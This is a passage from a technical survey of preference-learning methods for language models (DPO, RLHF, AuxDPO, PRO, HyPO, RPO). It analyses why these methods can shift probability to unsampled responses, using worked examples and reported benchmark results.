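Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusals on unsafe prompts, but its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with high CHES scores prevented this drop and worked better than adding a supervised term to the loss. The experiment shows that parameter sharing can make unsampled responses more likely, since harmful answers gained probability from comparisons intended to suppress them.

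### Squeezing and interference between prompts

Ren and Sutherland trace falling probabilities to the push against rejected responses. Pushing down a token in a softmax raises the other logits in proportion to their probabilities, so the most probable token gains most. The effect depends on how likely the rejected token already was. Here is one large gradient step against one of four tokens:

| | A | B | C | D |
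|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| After a step against D | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.002 |
| After a step against A | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

Pushing down the unlikely token D frees less than 0.01 of probability, but A gains 0.10, mostly from B and C. B becomes less likely even if it is the token raters wanted, although nobody rejected it. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* calls this the squeezing effect and uses it to explain why long runs of offline DPO make even the desired outputs less likely.

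Squeezing can't explain the single-token experiments by itself. When both tokens follow the same text, the upward and downward pushes on the other logits cancel exactly, leaving only the geometry described by Razin and colleagues. In longer responses, after the first token where the two responses differ, the rejected response's tokens follow different text from the preferred response's, and DPO only pushes down there. Shared parameters can then spread the squeezing to the preferred response.

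Later papers specify when squeezing is worst. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, attributes it to "easy negatives", rejected responses for which the loss is already small. DPO reduces the weight of pairs that contain them, but often not enough to suppress their noisy gradients. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) adds an explanation based on curvature, in which pushing down rejected responses makes the model's errors grow quickly in the directions where the loss curves most sharply.

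Kim and colleagues propose another cause, interference between training examples. They measured how one gradient step changed the log-probabilities of four responses to each of 64 prompts: the preferred response, the rejected one, a paraphrase of the preferred one and an unrelated one. A step on a single pair made the preferred response and its paraphrase more likely, made the rejected response less likely and barely affected the unrelated one. A step on all the pairs together made many of the preferred responses less likely.

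Kim and colleagues conclude that updates for similar responses interfere with each other. The comparison is suggestive, but their formula for the batch update sums the gradients instead of averaging them. The combined step was therefore probably much longer than a step on a single pair, which could also have contributed to the fall.

These explanations are compatible. Razin and colleagues isolate links between responses to one prompt, Kim and colleagues look at links across prompts, and squeezing comes from the gradient that those links transmit. Both probabilities can fall without this being a fault, as they must in Song and colleagues' corrected example. The fall is a fault when the responses that gain probability are worse than those that lose it.

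### How the preferred responses influence the result

If shared parameters decide which unsampled responses gain, the choice of training responses should matter even when no test prompt appears in the data. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* tested this on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. A reward model sorted five responses to each prompt from best to worst, and the experimenters varied which two formed the training pair. These are the resulting scores on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark that corrects for response length:

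| Preferred / rejected response | Open Assistant 2 prompts | UltraFeedback prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| Low / worst | 15.2 | 25.8 |
| High / worst | 17.4 | 30.9 |
| Best / worst | 20.9 | 36.5 |
| Best / high | 19.6 | 33.6 |

Improving the preferred responses raised the score much more than changing the rejected ones. In a further test, improving the preferred responses while keeping the quality gap similar raised the score by 7.1 to 8.7 points, whereas widening the gap with the same preferred responses raised it by only 0.8 to 1.4.

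These improvements on new prompts are hard to reconcile with the paper's theorem that unsampled responses keep their probabilities. They also give little support to the idea that bad rejected responses do much harm, since the pairs with the worst rejected responses scored highest. But this isn't a direct test of squeezing, because a response with a low reward-model score may still have a high probability under the language model.

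The paper derives a special case in which the preferred responses control training almost completely. Suppose that they come from a fixed source and the rejected ones from the current policy. For small β, DPO's gradient is approximately

−(β/2) × the average of ( ∇log π(y_w) − ∇log π(y_l) ).

The average of ∇log π(y) over responses sampled from π is zero because the probabilities add up to 1. The rejected term therefore vanishes, leaving supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses plus a smaller KL penalty. In the experiment, this version of DPO scored 37.6 on the UltraFeedback prompts, compared with 35.8 for supervised fine-tuning.

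Replacing some rejected responses with the model's own also helped more when the preferred responses were of high quality. With 10% of such data, the score rose from 34.5 to 39.4 for high-quality preferred responses, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 for low-quality ones.

Kim and colleagues improved the preferred responses in two rounds. For each prompt, they sampled 16 responses from the current model and used a reward model to pick the best from among these and the original preferred response. The resulting model beat one trained on the original data on 58.6% of new prompts.

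However, the reward model that chose the training responses also scored this contest. Over the same two rounds, accuracy fell from 76% to 69% on IFEval, which tests precise instruction-following, and from 81% to 77% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Kim and colleagues see no consistent evidence that the model learned to exploit flaws in the reward model. But the results show that a model's reward scores can improve on new prompts while skills that the comparisons didn't measure get worse.

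## Is full coverage enough when the model cannot represent every policy?

Full coverage isn't enough when the model can't represent the target policy. Such a model usually can't match every preference probability at once, so minimising DPO's loss trades off errors across pairs. The pairs that raters compare most often have the most influence on the result, even with unlimited data.

Take the running example and the small model whose three logits must be evenly spaced. Response 2 is the worst response, but the model has to place it between the other two. Suppose that raters now compare all three pairs, and that the loss uses their exact preferences:

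| Share of comparisons | DPO's minimiser | J |
|---|---|---|
| One third for each pair | (0.27, 0.33, 0.40) | 0.61 |
| 90% between 1 and 2, 5% for each other pair | (0.49, 0.31, 0.20) | 0.49 |
| 90% between 2 and 3, 5% for each other pair | (0.11, 0.26, 0.62) | 0.56 |
| Best policy the model can represent | (0.24, 0.32, 0.43) | 0.62 |

The untrained reference policy has a J of 0.60, so minimising the loss exactly on either lopsided dataset gives a worse policy than not training at all. If most comparisons are between responses 1 and 2, the best response becomes the least likely one.

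### How pair counts can reverse a preference

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* proves the general statement. Let n(y, y′) be the number of comparisons between y and y′, and let p and q again be the true and predicted preference probabilities. Minimising DPO's population loss is then the same as minimising

the sum of n(y, y′)·KL( p ‖ q ) over all pairs,

where the search covers only policies that the model can represent. If one of them makes every term zero, the counts don't matter. Otherwise they act as weights.

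The paper's example has three responses with rewards 1, 2 and 0 and a uniform reference policy. The model's policy has a single parameter θ and is proportional to (e^θ, e^−θ, 1). The logit of response 3 is therefore always halfway between the other two, although response 3 has the lowest reward. Comparisons between responses 1 and 3 pull θ up, because raters prefer response 1. Comparisons with response 2 pull θ down, because raters prefer response 2 to both of the others.

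| Comparisons (1–2, 2–3, 1–3) | Method | θ | Policy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Reference policy | 0 | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 1.00 |
| 5, 5, 50 | DPO | 0.40 | (0.47, 0.21, 0.32) | 0.90 |
| 5, 5, 50 | IPO | 0.10 | (0.37, 0.30, 0.33) | 0.97 |
| 10, 10, 10 | DPO | −0.43 | (0.21, 0.48, 0.31) | 1.17 |
| Either of these | AuxDPO (the proposed fix) | −0.50 | (0.19, 0.51, 0.30) | 1.20 |

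When 50 of the 60 comparisons are between responses 1 and 3, DPO makes the best response the least likely and the second-best the most likely, and the average reward falls below its starting value. When each pair is compared equally often by the same raters, DPO ranks the best response first. Exact preferences give the same DPO figures at β = 1, so noisy votes aren't the cause. Gradient descent isn't the cause either, because the figures come from the exact minimisers of the loss.

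RLHF can't fail this way if its reward model is accurate and its optimisation is perfect. It maximises J over the policies the model can represent, and the reference policy is one of them, so J can't fall. Since the KL penalty is never negative, the average reward can't fall either.

### Why this doesn't contradict the coverage theorem

This example has the best global coverage possible with three responses (C_glo = 3). Song and colleagues proved that global coverage is sufficient for DPO, but a remark in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* concludes that it is not.

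Both results are correct, because the theorem also assumes that the policy's implicit rewards have a mean squared error of at most ε on responses from π_ref. The one-parameter model can't satisfy this for small ε, because its error is 0.5 even with the best θ and free constant. At DPO's θ of 0.40, the error is 1.04.

The theorem's bound is proportional to C_glo·√ε, which is about 3.1 here, while the actual shortfall in J is only 0.46. The bound holds but is too loose to be useful. Coverage lets accuracy on the sampled responses carry over to all the others, but it can't make the model more accurate than its policy class allows.

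### AuxDPO

The proposed fix, AuxDPO, gives each response in the data an extra trainable number δ(y), which the loss adds to the implicit reward. These offsets let the loss fit preferences that the policy can't express. Without a restriction they could absorb everything and leave the policy untrained, so AuxDPO requires that

the average of δ(y)·∇log π_ref(y) over y ∼ π_ref is zero.

Changes to the reward that satisfy this condition don't affect which policy RLHF would produce, as long as that policy stays close to the reference policy.

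In the example, the condition becomes δ(1) = δ(2). The offsets can move responses 1 and 2 together relative to response 3, which removes the halfway restriction from the loss. Then θ only has to match the reward gap between responses 1 and 2, which is −1, so 2θ = −1 at β = 1, whatever the pair counts are.

The guarantee holds only when β is large. At β = 1, the θ that maximises J is about −1.0 and gives a J of 1.15, whereas AuxDPO's θ of −0.5 gives 1.12. At β = 10, the two θ values are much closer, at −0.053 and −0.050. Practitioners often use a β of about 0.1.

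The theory also fits large models poorly. A batch contains far fewer responses than the model has parameters, so the gradients in the condition are usually linearly independent. In that case, only offsets of zero satisfy the condition exactly. The implementation for large models replaces the condition with a penalty and adds a small bonus for non-zero offsets. Its results therefore support this modified procedure more than they support the theorem.

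AuxDPO did better than DPO in experiments with Llama 3.1 8B. The model was trained on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in subjects such as law and chemistry. Its accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO, 31.7% with IPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. On the law questions, DPO lowered accuracy from 27.3% to 23.6%, while AuxDPO raised it to 34.5%. The gap between DPO and AuxDPO was smaller when the training data came from MMLU-Pro itself, with DPO reaching 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%.

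A further experiment is closer to the theory because it deliberately restricted the model by training only some of its parameters. AuxDPO clearly outperformed DPO when training changed only the last layer or a small add-on to it. However, AuxDPO reserved about three times as much memory as DPO on most of the GPUs used for the 8-billion-parameter model. The slides for the paper's oral presentation at ICLR 2026 describe DPO's solutions as projections that are sensitive to the distribution of the preference data.

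### When RLHF wins and when DPO wins

RLHF's advantage in the example depends on an accurate reward model, but a reward model can be too restricted as well. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare the two methods with unlimited data, perfect optimisation and comparisons sampled from π_ref:

| Reward model can represent the true reward | Policy model can represent π\* | Which method reaches the higher J |
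|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Equal, both reach π\* |
| Yes | No | RLHF, or equal |
| No | Yes | DPO, or equal |
| No | No, and both models have the same restrictions | Equal |
| No | No, and one model is more flexible | Either |

Both rows in which a single model is restricted come from the same example with three responses. Two responses have a reward of 1 and the third has a reward of 0. The reference policy is uniform, and the restriction again holds the third response halfway between the other two. Comparing the third response with each of the others pulls the model in opposite directions, and these effects cancel.

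If the restriction applies to the policy, DPO stays at the reference policy for every β. At β = 0.1, that policy has a J of 0.67, while RLHF can reach about 0.89 by making one of the two good responses almost certain. If the restriction applies to the reward model instead, the model learns the same reward for all three responses, so RLHF stays at the reference policy, while DPO reaches π\*.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* criticises this example for its symmetry. DPO leaves the policy unchanged here, but it can make the policy worse when the rewards and pair counts are unequal.

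Shi and colleagues argue that the policy is more likely than the reward model to be too restricted. A reward model only has to score complete responses, whereas a policy writes one token at a time and at every token has to reflect how good the possible continuations are, which depends on both the reward and the reference policy. However, developers have often used reward models much smaller than their policies. Shi and colleagues cite a 2022 system with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and a 175-billion-parameter policy.

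Comparisons sampled from the current policy don't necessarily help. Shi and colleagues give a numerical example with a restricted policy in which DPO still performs worse than RLHF, even with a sampler designed to make DPO's gradient resemble that of J. But when both models have the same restrictions, such sampling can make DPO perform better than RLHF.

They also prove that RLHF can need less data even when neither model is restricted. In their task, responses have two tokens, and the reward for the first token depends on only k of its d features. A reward model that exploits this sparsity has squared error of at most order √(k·log d/n) after n comparisons. DPO's implicit reward for the first token also includes the value of what may follow, which depends on many more features. Its error is at least of order d/n.

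As n grows, d/n falls faster than the square root, so these bounds favour RLHF only while n is below roughly d²/(k·log d). With 1,000 features, of which 5 matter, that threshold is about 29,000 comparisons if we ignore constants. The theorem therefore establishes an advantage for RLHF only when data is scarce.

Shi and colleagues ran their experiments on a safety dataset with GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019. As the table predicts, RLHF outperformed an online version of DPO when they froze half of the policy's layers, and DPO did better when they weakened the reward model. As they reduced the data from 9,000 comparisons to 1,000, a trained reward model also became more accurate than DPO's implicit rewards. The models are small and old, so these results illustrate the theory but don't show how large the effects are in current systems.

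### Does DPO also need a good reference policy?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) claim in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that DPO relies on a hidden assumption unrelated to the model's flexibility. According to their Theorem 3.5, DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if the target policy gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one, for every pair in the data. This condition fails when the reference policy favours the worse response so strongly that the reward can't make up for it.

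The standard derivation of DPO doesn't need this assumption, because it uses only the difference between two log-ratios and doesn't depend on which response is more probable. Yang and colleagues concede in an appendix that the substitution is valid either way.

The theorem fails for the population loss in a case with two responses. Let the rewards be ln 2 and 0, β = 1, and the reference policy (0.1, 0.9). The target policy is then (0.18, 0.82), which still favours the worse response, so the supposed assumption is violated. Raters prefer response 1 with probability 2/3. DPO matches this preference when π(1)/π(2) is twice its reference value of 1/9. The resulting ratio of 2/9 gives exactly the target policy.

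Yang and colleagues reach a different conclusion because they place DPO's optimum at infinity, arguing that its loss always falls as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. That is true only when the votes are unanimous, and here a third of them go the other way. Unanimous votes also put DPO's optimum at infinity when the assumption holds. The condition is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the two methods to agree, and Yang and colleagues are describing the known problem of too few votes per pair.

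They are right that the target policy can favour a response that raters dislike, and they find that this is common. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β = 0.1, the condition failed for 45.5% of the pairs in a standard dataset. But a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so longer responses tend to have lower log-probabilities, however good they are. A violation may therefore often reflect length more than quality. Such violations are also a property of J itself, so RLHF has them as well.

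Their remedy, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), changes the objective. It adds a bonus to J for making preferred responses more probable than rejected ones, which leads to a DPO loss with an extra margin of

γ·( 1/π_ref(y_w) + 1/π_ref(y_l) ).

Taken literally, this margin is enormous for whole responses. For two 100-token responses in which each token has probability 1/2, it is about 6 × 10²⁹ at the γ of 0.25 used in the experiments. The loss would then keep pushing every pair apart at full strength, unless the implementation rescales the probabilities.

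CPO scored 32.6% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, compared with 28.9% for DPO. The difference was larger when Yang and colleagues first made the reference policy worse by fine-tuning it on rejected responses. When they used a fifth of the data for this, CPO's length-controlled score on AlpacaEval 2 was 27.6% and DPO's was 17.2%. This suggests that a margin helps when training starts from a poor model. CPO aims at a different policy from π\*, so these results aren't evidence that it gets closer to π\*.

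### Raters who want different things

Even a model that can represent every policy can be unable to fit the preferences if the raters disagree systematically. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) studies a population with several types of user. Each type follows Bradley–Terry with its own rewards, but the mixture generally doesn't follow Bradley–Terry with any rewards. The "true optimum" therefore needs a new definition, and the paper uses the policy that maximises J for the average reward across types.

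Even with full coverage and unlimited data, DPO doesn't find this policy, because it ranks responses relative to the reference policy by their average win rate against μ. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average reward | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

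Response 2 has the highest average reward. If μ samples response 3 with probability 0.02 and the other two equally often, DPO also ranks response 2 first. If the probability of response 3 rises to 0.04, DPO ranks response 1 first. This small change reverses the order of responses 1 and 2 because their win rates are almost tied in both cases.

To see how often this could matter, Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for different political groups from 1,519 questions in Pew opinion surveys. Changing the sampling distribution could change how the answers rank by win rate for 306 questions, and the top answer for 136.

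Anonymous votes can't solve the problem, because the same votes are compatible with different average rewards. Shirali and colleagues therefore consider much richer data, in which one user of every type votes on every pair. With this information a loss of the DPO kind can find the optimum, and the reason is a property of the logistic function, σ(z)/σ(−z) = exp(z). Let Δ_u be the reward of y minus the reward of y′ for type u. The chance that all types prefer y, divided by the chance that all prefer y′, is the product of exp(Δ_u) over the types. If there are U types and Δ is the average of the Δ_u, then

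the probability that a unanimous vote favours y = σ( U·Δ ).

So it is enough to keep the unanimous pairs and run DPO on them with the difference in implicit rewards multiplied by U. In the example, 73% of unanimous votes between responses 1 and 2 favour response 2. This equals σ(2 × 0.5), which gives the correct average difference of 0.5.

The drawback is that unanimity can be rare. The two types agree on responses 1 and 2 less than 1% of the time, so this loss discards over 99% of those comparisons. With ten types that are all indifferent between two responses, it would keep only 0.2% of comparisons.

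Changing the loss does not avoid this problem. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, every consistent loss must ignore all pairs on which the types disagree. The theorem covers losses that depend on the prompt and responses only through their probabilities under π and π_ref, as DPO and IPO do. A direct loss therefore cannot both be consistent and use its data efficiently.

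Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging their rewards uses all the votes. The averaged reward can then be used to relabel the pairs for DPO, but this requires the reward models that DPO otherwise does without.

Shirali and colleagues also tested the consistent loss on Llama-3-8B with three simulated annotator types, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. The trained policy's implicit rewards agreed with the average reward on 71.7% of test pairs, compared with 67.4% for ordinary DPO. To produce the training labels, they redrew the three votes on each pair until all three matched, so every pair yielded a usable label. The comparison therefore leaves out the drawback that their theorem identifies.

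## Can the loss be changed so that unsampled responses are pinned down?

A modified loss can have a single minimiser even if some responses are never sampled. But no comparison involves those responses, so the probability they receive comes from an assumption built into the loss.

### The same problem in logged data

Researchers who work on recommender systems and search engines have a similar problem. Their data are logs in which a system chose an action for each user, such as a film to recommend, and recorded a reward, such as a click. They want to use the logs to find a better policy. The usual tool, inverse propensity weighting, estimates the average reward of a new policy π as

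the average of r(y)·π(y)/π₀(y) over the logged actions y,

where π₀ is the logging policy that chose them. An action that π takes twice as often as π₀ counts double. This estimate is correct on average if π₀ sometimes takes every action that π takes.

Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, study logging policies that never choose some actions. An action missing from the logs adds nothing to the estimated average reward, which amounts to assuming that its reward is zero. Suppose the logs record true rewards, which in the running example are ln 2, 0 and ln 3, and π₀ picks responses 1 and 2 equally often but never picks response 3. The estimate for the target policy (1/3, 1/6, 1/2) then converges to 0.23 instead of the true average reward of 0.78, because it omits response 3's contribution of 0.55.

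The result also changes if we add a constant to every reward. A policy that always gives response 3 has an estimate of 0 whatever the constant. It beats all the others if we subtract 2 from every reward, because their estimates are then negative, and it comes last if we add 2. In experiments by Sachdeva and colleagues, shifting rewards from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] badly hurt the method.

Their Theorem 1 shows that more logs don't help. For any class of policies that includes π₀, there are rewards for which the method can choose a bad policy even with infinite data. Its shortfall is at least the range of the rewards times the largest probability that any policy in the class gives to unlogged actions. (The published proof needs rewards that are never negative, but a mirror-image example works when they are never positive.)

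Sachdeva and colleagues compare three remedies:

- **Restrict the actions.** The policy never takes an unlogged action. The target policy (1/3, 1/6, 1/2) becomes (2/3, 1/3, 0), which makes the estimate unbiased but rules out good actions that π₀ never tried.
- **Fill in the missing rewards.** The method gives unlogged actions either the lowest possible reward or a prediction from a regression model.
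- **Restrict the policies.** The method considers only policies that give unlogged actions a total probability of at most κ. The average of π(y)/π₀(y) over the logs estimates 1 minus that probability, so nobody has to list the unlogged actions.

In the experiments, restricting the actions did poorly, and using predicted rewards helped only when the regression model was good. Restricting the policies worked well throughout. On an image-classification task, accuracy fell only from 88.4% to 84.7% as the share of unlogged actions rose from 43% to 81%.

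Modified versions of DPO use similar ideas for different purposes. Some are designed to have a unique minimiser, some to keep the policy near the reference policy, and some to match the best policy that the data cover. A loss can achieve any of these without having the target policy π\* as its minimiser.

### Splitting DPO's loss into two parts

In *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, Guo, Li and Chen (2025) aim for a loss with a unique minimiser. Their method, PRO, starts by splitting DPO's population loss into a part that depends on the votes and a part that doesn't.

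The split is easiest to see for a single pair. Let p and q again be the true and predicted preference probabilities, and let z = s(y) − s(y′), so that q = σ(z). Since log q − log(1 − q) = z, the pair's cross-entropy is

−p·log q − (1 − p)·log(1 − q) = −(p − 1/2)·z + KL(1/2 ‖ q) + log 2.

Here KL(1/2 ‖ q) is the divergence between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads with probability q. The first term on the right falls at a constant rate as z moves in the direction that raters prefer. The second term doesn't depend on the votes and grows as z moves away from zero, so it pulls the ratio of the two responses' probabilities back towards its value under the reference policy.

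Averaging over all pairs gives, up to a constant,

−β·( average of (w(y) − 1/2)·log π(y) over y ∼ μ ) + (1/2)·( average of KL( 1/2 ‖ σ(s(y) − s(y′)) ) over y, y′ ∼ μ ),

where w(y) is again the win rate of y against μ. Guo and colleagues call the two parts the optimiser and the regulariser.

A regulariser that averages over every possible response is zero only when π equals π_ref. But DPO's sampled loss computes the regulariser from labelled pairs alone, so it constrains only the ratios between the probabilities of labelled responses. Halving the probabilities of responses 1 and 2, for example, doesn't change the regulariser. Guo and colleagues call this the root cause of the underdetermination.

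But multiplying the probability of every labelled response by the same number doesn't change the optimiser either, because the values of w(y) − 1/2 average to zero over the data. In the running example with only responses 1 and 2 compared, the win rates are 7/12 and 5/12 (counting a response against itself as a tie), and the optimiser depends only on log π(1) − log π(2).

The proposed remedy still makes sense because the regulariser needs no votes, so a developer can compute it over responses that no rater has seen. PRO still computes the optimiser on the labelled data, but averages the regulariser over a distribution ν that gives every response positive probability, and multiplies that average by a number α.

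### One "hyper response" for everything unsampled

Averaging over every possible response takes too much computation, so PRO treats all the unsampled responses as one item, the hyper response H. Its probability is 1 minus the total probability of the labelled responses, which DPO computes anyway. The regulariser then only compares the labelled responses with each other and with H.

Guo and colleagues prove in Theorem 4.1 that if the loss has minimisers both with and without this shortcut, they agree on the probability of each labelled response and on the total probability of H, which is C·π_ref(H) for some constant C. For a labelled response y, π(y)/π_ref(y) is above C if its win rate is above 1/2 and below C if its win rate is below 1/2.

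The two versions differ inside H. The full regulariser gives every unsampled response the same ratio C, so these responses keep their relative probabilities from the reference policy. The shortcut fixes only their total probability, so it removes one of the dimensions along which DPO's minimisers can vary. This makes the policy unique if only one response is unsampled, as in the running example, but a language model has about 10^470 such dimensions.

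Guo and colleagues accept that the shortcut can't tell responses in H apart. They argue that the fixed total prevents any one response's probability from growing indefinitely, and that most of these responses start out extremely rare. The first argument is weak for long responses, because H then has a total probability of almost 1, so the fixed total hardly restricts any one response.

### A unique minimiser can still be wrong

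In the running example, let ν be uniform and α = β = 1. Only responses 1 and 2 appear in the data, each half the time, and raters prefer response 1 with probability 2/3. By Theorem 3.2 of Guo and colleagues, the minimiser satisfies, for every response y,

α·( average of σ(s(y) − s(y′)) − 1/2 over y′ ∼ ν ) = ( share of y in the data / ν(y) )·( w(y) − 1/2 ).

For response 3 the right-hand side is zero, which puts its implicit reward exactly halfway between those of responses 1 and 2. Up to a constant, the three implicit rewards are therefore d, −d and 0. For response 1 the right-hand side is (1/2)/(1/3) × 1/12 = 1/8, so

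σ(2d) + σ(d) − 1 = 3/8,

which gives d ≈ 0.535. The policy is proportional to (e^d, e^−d, 1), or about (0.52, 0.18, 0.30).

The target is (1/3, 1/6, 1/2). PRO's policy has a J of 0.604, compared with 0.597 for the untrained reference policy and 0.693 for the target.

Changing α or ν can't fix this, because PRO always gives an unsampled response a lower ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) than a labelled response that wins more than half its comparisons. But in the target policy, response 3 has a ratio of 1.5 and response 1 has a ratio of 1.

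PRO also gets the sampled responses wrong here, making response 1 about 2.9 times as likely as response 2. The votes imply a ratio of 2, which DPO would match. For pairwise data, Guo and colleagues suggest settings that amount to α = 9/4 in this example. PRO is then equivalent to DPO with invented votes in which H ties with every labelled response. This gives probabilities of about (0.41, 0.26, 0.33), with a ratio of 1.6, because the invented ties bring the probabilities of responses 1 and 2 closer together.

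The invented ties do help when votes are unanimous. With a single vote for response 1, DPO has no finite minimiser, but PRO with α = 9/4 ends at about (0.59, 0.13, 0.28). This requires a strong enough regulariser. At α = 1, PRO has no minimiser for that vote either.

### PRO in practice

For real responses, H has a probability of almost exactly 1 under both π and π_ref, so its implicit reward is close to zero. Guo and colleagues set it to exactly zero in all their reported experiments. The loss they trained with therefore penalises moving each labelled response away from its reference probability, but doesn't directly constrain any unsampled response. DPO, by contrast, constrains only the ratio between two labelled responses.

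This change improved results. When they trained Pythia-6.9B, a model from 2023, on a dialogue dataset with β = 0.1, DPO's responses became much longer and its win rate fell during training. PRO's length and win rate stayed close to their values at the first evaluation. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback and reported each method's best result over several values of β:

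| Benchmark | Before preference training | DPO | PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 8.7 | 18.4 | 20.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw win rate | 4.3 | 19.8 | 19.6 |
| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | 4.87 | 5.52 | 6.06 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 2.4 | 19.2 | 29.0 |
| ARC (science questions) | 51.5 | 61.8 | 61.3 |

PRO followed precise instructions clearly better than DPO and did about as well on some of the other tests. During training, PRO made the preferred responses more likely than they were under the reference policy, whereas DPO eventually made them less likely. These results suggest that anchoring the labelled responses helps, but they don't measure how close either policy is to π\*.

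The win rate can depend heavily on α. PRO also accepts ratings of single responses, and Guo and colleagues tested it this way after deleting 99% of the desirable responses from the dialogue data. The win rate was 5.6% at α = 2.5 and 57.2% at α = 17.5, above the 53.4% they obtained with all the data. Their theory only requires α to be large enough for a minimiser to exist.

### Penalising the policy's own responses

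HyPO, from Song and colleagues, adds λ·KL(π ‖ π_ref) to DPO's loss to keep the policy near the reference policy, and estimates this term from the policy's own responses. At each step, the current policy answers a batch of prompts, and the penalty lowers the probability of answers that have become more likely than under the reference policy. These answers don't need labels. If the policy starts to produce responses that aren't in the comparisons, they appear in its samples and the penalty applies to them.

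Drawing the samples from the current policy matters. Song and colleagues note that several other methods penalise the reversed divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), which needs samples only from the reference policy. This takes less computation, but the reversed divergence barely increases when the policy moves to responses that the reference policy avoids. If a policy shifts 1% of its probability to a response whose reference probability is 10⁻³⁰, KL(π_ref ‖ π) rises by only 0.01, while KL(π ‖ π_ref) rises by 0.63.

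In theory, HyPO minimises DPO's loss subject to KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ 2R′/β, where R′ is the bound on learned rewards in RLHF. RLHF's guarantee under local coverage then also applies to HyPO. In practice R′ is unknown, so Song and colleagues replace the constraint with a KL penalty of fixed weight λ.

If the true rewards also lie between −R′ and R′, π\* satisfies the constraint and remains the minimiser under full coverage. A penalty with fixed weight λ, however, moves the minimiser towards the reference policy even when the data are complete, because DPO's derivation already accounts for the KL penalty through β.

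In the running example, with R′ = ln 3 and β = 1, the constraint has no effect. It allows a KL divergence of up to 2.2, but the divergence can't exceed ln 3 ≈ 1.1 when the reference policy makes all three responses equally likely. Every policy that minimises DPO's loss is therefore still allowed. With a very small fixed λ, the loss selects about (0.44, 0.22, 0.35), which is the closest of these policies to the reference policy. It has a J of 0.64, but the loss would select the same policy even if response 3 were terrible.

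The 2024 experiments used models that are now old. On a summarisation task with Pythia 2.8B, HyPO won 50.5% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, while DPO won 44.4%. HyPO's KL divergence from the reference policy was 49, compared with 69 for DPO. With Pythia 1.4B, the win rates were 46.4% for HyPO and 42.2% for DPO. HyPO penalises KL divergence directly, so the win rates are stronger evidence than the lower divergence.

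Song and colleagues also trained the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model's MT-Bench score fell from 8.10 to 7.75 with DPO but only to 8.09 with HyPO. Its length-controlled AlpacaEval score rose from 26.0 to 28.4 with DPO and to 30.7 with HyPO.

HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO at summarisation, but it doesn't need a reward model or PPO's additional value network. It does need fresh samples throughout training. Guo and colleagues wanted to avoid this sampling, and say that generating text is typically 10 to 100 times slower than training on it.

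### Pessimism and the supervised term

Pessimistic methods, which assume the worst about poorly covered responses, are designed to do as well as any policy that the data cover. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) shows how to implement this idea with a simple addition to DPO's loss.

They begin with a game in which an adversary chooses the reward function r that makes the policy look worst, but has to pay for contradicting the votes. The policy π should maximise the smallest value, over all r, of

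η·( average of r over π − average of r over π_base − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) ) + L(r).

L(r) is the Bradley–Terry loss of r on the comparisons, and η sets how pessimistic the method is. The method needs the baseline policy π_base because the comparisons provide information only about differences in reward.

Now suppose we can swap the order, so that the adversary chooses r first. The best reply to r is the usual policy, π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z, which makes the expression in brackets β·log Z minus the average of r over π_base. Replacing r(y) with β·log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) + β·log Z cancels the two copies of β·log Z. Up to a constant, what remains is

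(DPO loss of π) − ηβ·( average of log π(y) over y ∼ π_base ).

The second term is an ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss on responses from π_base. Liu and colleagues call the method regularised preference optimisation (RPO) and use the preferred responses in the dataset as π_base. Others had already combined DPO with a supervised term, and this derivation gives a theoretical reason for doing so.

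In the running example, response 1 makes up two thirds of the preferred responses and response 2 one third. The supervised term is smallest at the policy (2/3, 1/3, 0), which gives response 3 zero probability. This policy also minimises DPO's loss, so it is RPO's minimiser for every positive η.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a similar example in which the unsampled response is the worst of three, so eliminating it is good. RPO would also eliminate it if it were the best.

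The next table shows what each loss does in the running example at β = 1, both when response 3 is good and when it is bad. The version with "reference responses" uses π_ref as π_base.

| Loss | Policy | J if r(3) = ln 3 | J if r(3) = −ln 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.60 | −0.54 |
| PRO, α = 1 | (0.52, 0.18, 0.30) | 0.60 | −0.43 |
| PRO, α = 9/4 | (0.41, 0.26, 0.33) | 0.63 | −0.49 |
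| HyPO, very small λ | (0.44, 0.22, 0.35) | 0.64 | −0.53 |
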